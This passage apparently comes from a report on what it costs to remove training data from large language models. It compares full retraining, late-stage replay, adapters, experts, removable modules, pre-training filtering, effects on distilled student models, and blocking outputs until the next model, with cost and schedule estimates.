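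*FlexOlmo* uses 2.5 times as much computation with three experts active, which would add $29 million a year to the cost of serving the example model. A developer with only one removable archive could run just two experts and pay less.

The compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use can convert lost quality into a dollar cost. With half the labels missing, GRAM's ratio on core text was 0.96, equivalent to wasting 4% of the training run, or $2.7 million in the example. The remaining $0.7 million in the table is for labelling, which takes at most 1% of training computation.

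A developer that sells five versions of a model can use modules to avoid spending $320 million on training and post-training four extra filtered models. Keeping those four models loaded while idle would cost only about $0.8 million a year, since each has 800 gigabytes of weights and needs at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. A developer with enough users for each version would lose little by serving separate models, but it would still have to train them.

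The preparation figures leave out experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to work such as trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on needing to be sure that "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before a long run. A developer who adopts modules or source-specific neurons would have to repeat some of those trials for the new design. Full retraining and late placement are less risky because they change much less.

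### Testing the new model again

A model with changed weights is a new model, even if the developer removed only a thousandth of its training data. Post-training done on the old weights doesn't carry over, and neither do safety test results. The developer has to check again whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and whether it still works for customers.

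If testing takes two weeks, full retraining on 16,000 GPUs takes 102 days: 75 for pretraining, 13 for post-training and 14 for testing. That exceeds even the GDPR's extended limit of three months. Replaying only the last tenth of pretraining, then repeating post-training and testing, takes about 35 days. This misses a one-month deadline but meets the extended one if the developer starts a new replay at least every 55 days. More GPUs would shorten the training but not necessarily the tests. Frontier runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018 to longer training.

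After deleting an expert or adapter, a developer doesn't need to retrain the model but does need to test it. The remaining parts may behave differently together, and the removed part may have contributed to the model's refusals. The developer can test the model in advance with and without each removable part. This is practical for a few archives, but the number of combinations doubles with each added module. GRAM's four modules already give 16, though the developer only needs to test the combinations it intends to serve.

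The zeros in the first table also depend on the removable part having been off during post-training. If it was on, exact removal requires repeating post-training, which costs another $12 million.

### Requests arrive in a stream

Bourtoule and colleagues use a rate of one request per million records, which would mean about 10,000 requests for the example's roughly 10 billion documents. If they all arrive within a year, the schedule affects the cost more than the choice of design does.

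| Schedule | Yearly cost | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining after every request | $800 billion | $80 million |
| Full retraining every month | $960 million | $96,000 |
| Replay of the last tenth every month | $224 million | $22,000 |
| Full retraining once a year | $80 million | $8,000 |

Monthly replays would also occupy 16,000 GPUs for about 250 days of the year. They work only if all the requests concern data from the last tenth of training. A request to remove an earlier document needs a longer replay or has to wait for the next full run. Sharding doesn't help because batches of this size would affect nearly every shard.

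Batching removal requests works best when the requesters can wait. A publisher's licence ends on a known date, so the developer can schedule the removal of its data together with personal requests. A court order may come at any time and require a separate run, so the developer should budget for a few urgent removals as well as the regular ones.

### Models trained on the first model

Developers often train smaller "student" models to imitate a large "teacher" model. Suppose a student with 40 billion parameters learns from the teacher's predicted probabilities on 5 trillion tokens of text. Training the student takes $1.2\times10^{24}$ operations, and running the teacher over the text takes $4\times10^{24}$. At training utilization, the total costs $9.8 million.

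With three such students, exact removal from the whole family costs $29 million more, which exceeds the $19 million for replaying the end of the large model's training. This extra cost also applies to designs in which deletion is otherwise free. If the publisher's expert was on when the teacher supplied those probabilities, deleting it from the teacher leaves its influence in all three students. The developer could avoid this by switching off the teacher's removable parts whenever it trains students, but the students would then learn less about the subjects those parts cover.

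### Blocking now and waiting for the next run

The simplest policy needs no special training design. The developer blocks the relevant outputs immediately, deletes the data from the training set, and trains the next model without it. Blocking the outputs with a filter model 1% as large as the main one would cost about $200,000 a year if the filter ran on every answer. Leaving the data out of an already planned training run costs almost nothing.

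There is a good case for waiting until the next model to remove data. Leading companies replace their models often, and each new one tends to use much more compute. If the next run uses five times as much, retraining the old model would take a fifth of its successor's compute, and the retrained model would soon be obsolete. Designs that make removal easier can also make the model worse for every user, even if no one ever requests a removal.

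With a new full run every year, a request waits six months on average for the run to start, then 102 days for training and testing, or about nine months in total. A late replay takes about five weeks. Spending the extra $19 million therefore removes the data in one batch of requests about eight months sooner. That's a poor use of money if the person making the request only wants a chatbot to stop repeating an address, which the filter can do on the first day.

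To keep the data out of the new model, the developer has to start it from random weights, which was not done for Apertus 1.5, and can't train it on the old model's answers. The developer also has to retire the old model, including any copies kept for particular customers.

Waiting fails when a law, contract or court requires the weights themselves to change by a certain date. In the *GEMA* case, the Munich court refused OpenAI a six-month grace period, which is shorter than the average wait here. Waiting can also fail if outsiders can fine-tune the model, since they may bring back what the filter was hiding or use the model in ways the filter misses.

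A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on removing hazardous knowledge later, so it has to remove that knowledge before publication. For personal or copyrighted data, no design lets the developer recall copies of the weights that people already have, but a replay can produce a replacement model without the data sooner.

### Matching designs to demands

For one person's scattered documents, blocking and waiting is usually the sensible choice if it satisfies the law. Otherwise, the developer should place the sources most likely to attract requests late in training and process requests in batches. Adapters and searchable stores cost less per request, but the developer must keep all of a person's data out of the main model, which is difficult when the same text appears on many sites.

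A publisher's archive is the strongest case for a special design because the source is identifiable, the contract often has an end date, and 15 billion tokens are enough to train a useful adapter. A store is better if the publisher may withdraw individual articles, and an expert suits a much larger archive. A developer who wants to keep one ordinary model can put the archive at the end of training and pay to replay that stage without it when the licence expires.

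For a hazardous field, filtering is the best starting point if nobody needs the knowledge. Modules are worth considering when approved users do need it, or when many labels are missing. They give a weaker guarantee than filtering, but a developer can test whether the remaining ability is below the limit it set.

| Design | Demand it suits best | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Shards with separate models | Frequent requests to a small classifier | An image network with about 25 million parameters |
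| Replay with late placement | Archives, and batches of personal requests | 2.8 billion parameters, in further training on one GPU |
| Adapters | A named source with a moderate amount of text | 13 billion parameters, in fine-tuning |
| Searchable store | Single articles or records | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Expert for each owner | A large archive or an institution's data | 37 billion parameters, 20 billion active |
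| Removable modules | Hazardous fields that approved users need | 5 billion parameters |
| Neurons for each source | Many named sources, with private weights | 1 billion parameters |
| Filtering before training | Hazardous fields that nobody needs | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Approximate unlearning | Urgent suppression in a finished model | At least 35 billion parameters |

Compute estimates for larger models are more reliable than any prediction of how well these designs would work in them, because the number of operations can be calculated from the size of the model and its data. No similar calculation can be used to predict how much knowledge would leak from a module or how well a router would handle hundreds of experts. Replay depends less on how the model learns, but its engineering would have to change greatly. Abdullah X's replay of the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 52 minutes on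 one GPU, while replaying even the last tenth of the example's pretraining would take 2.9 million GPU-hours.
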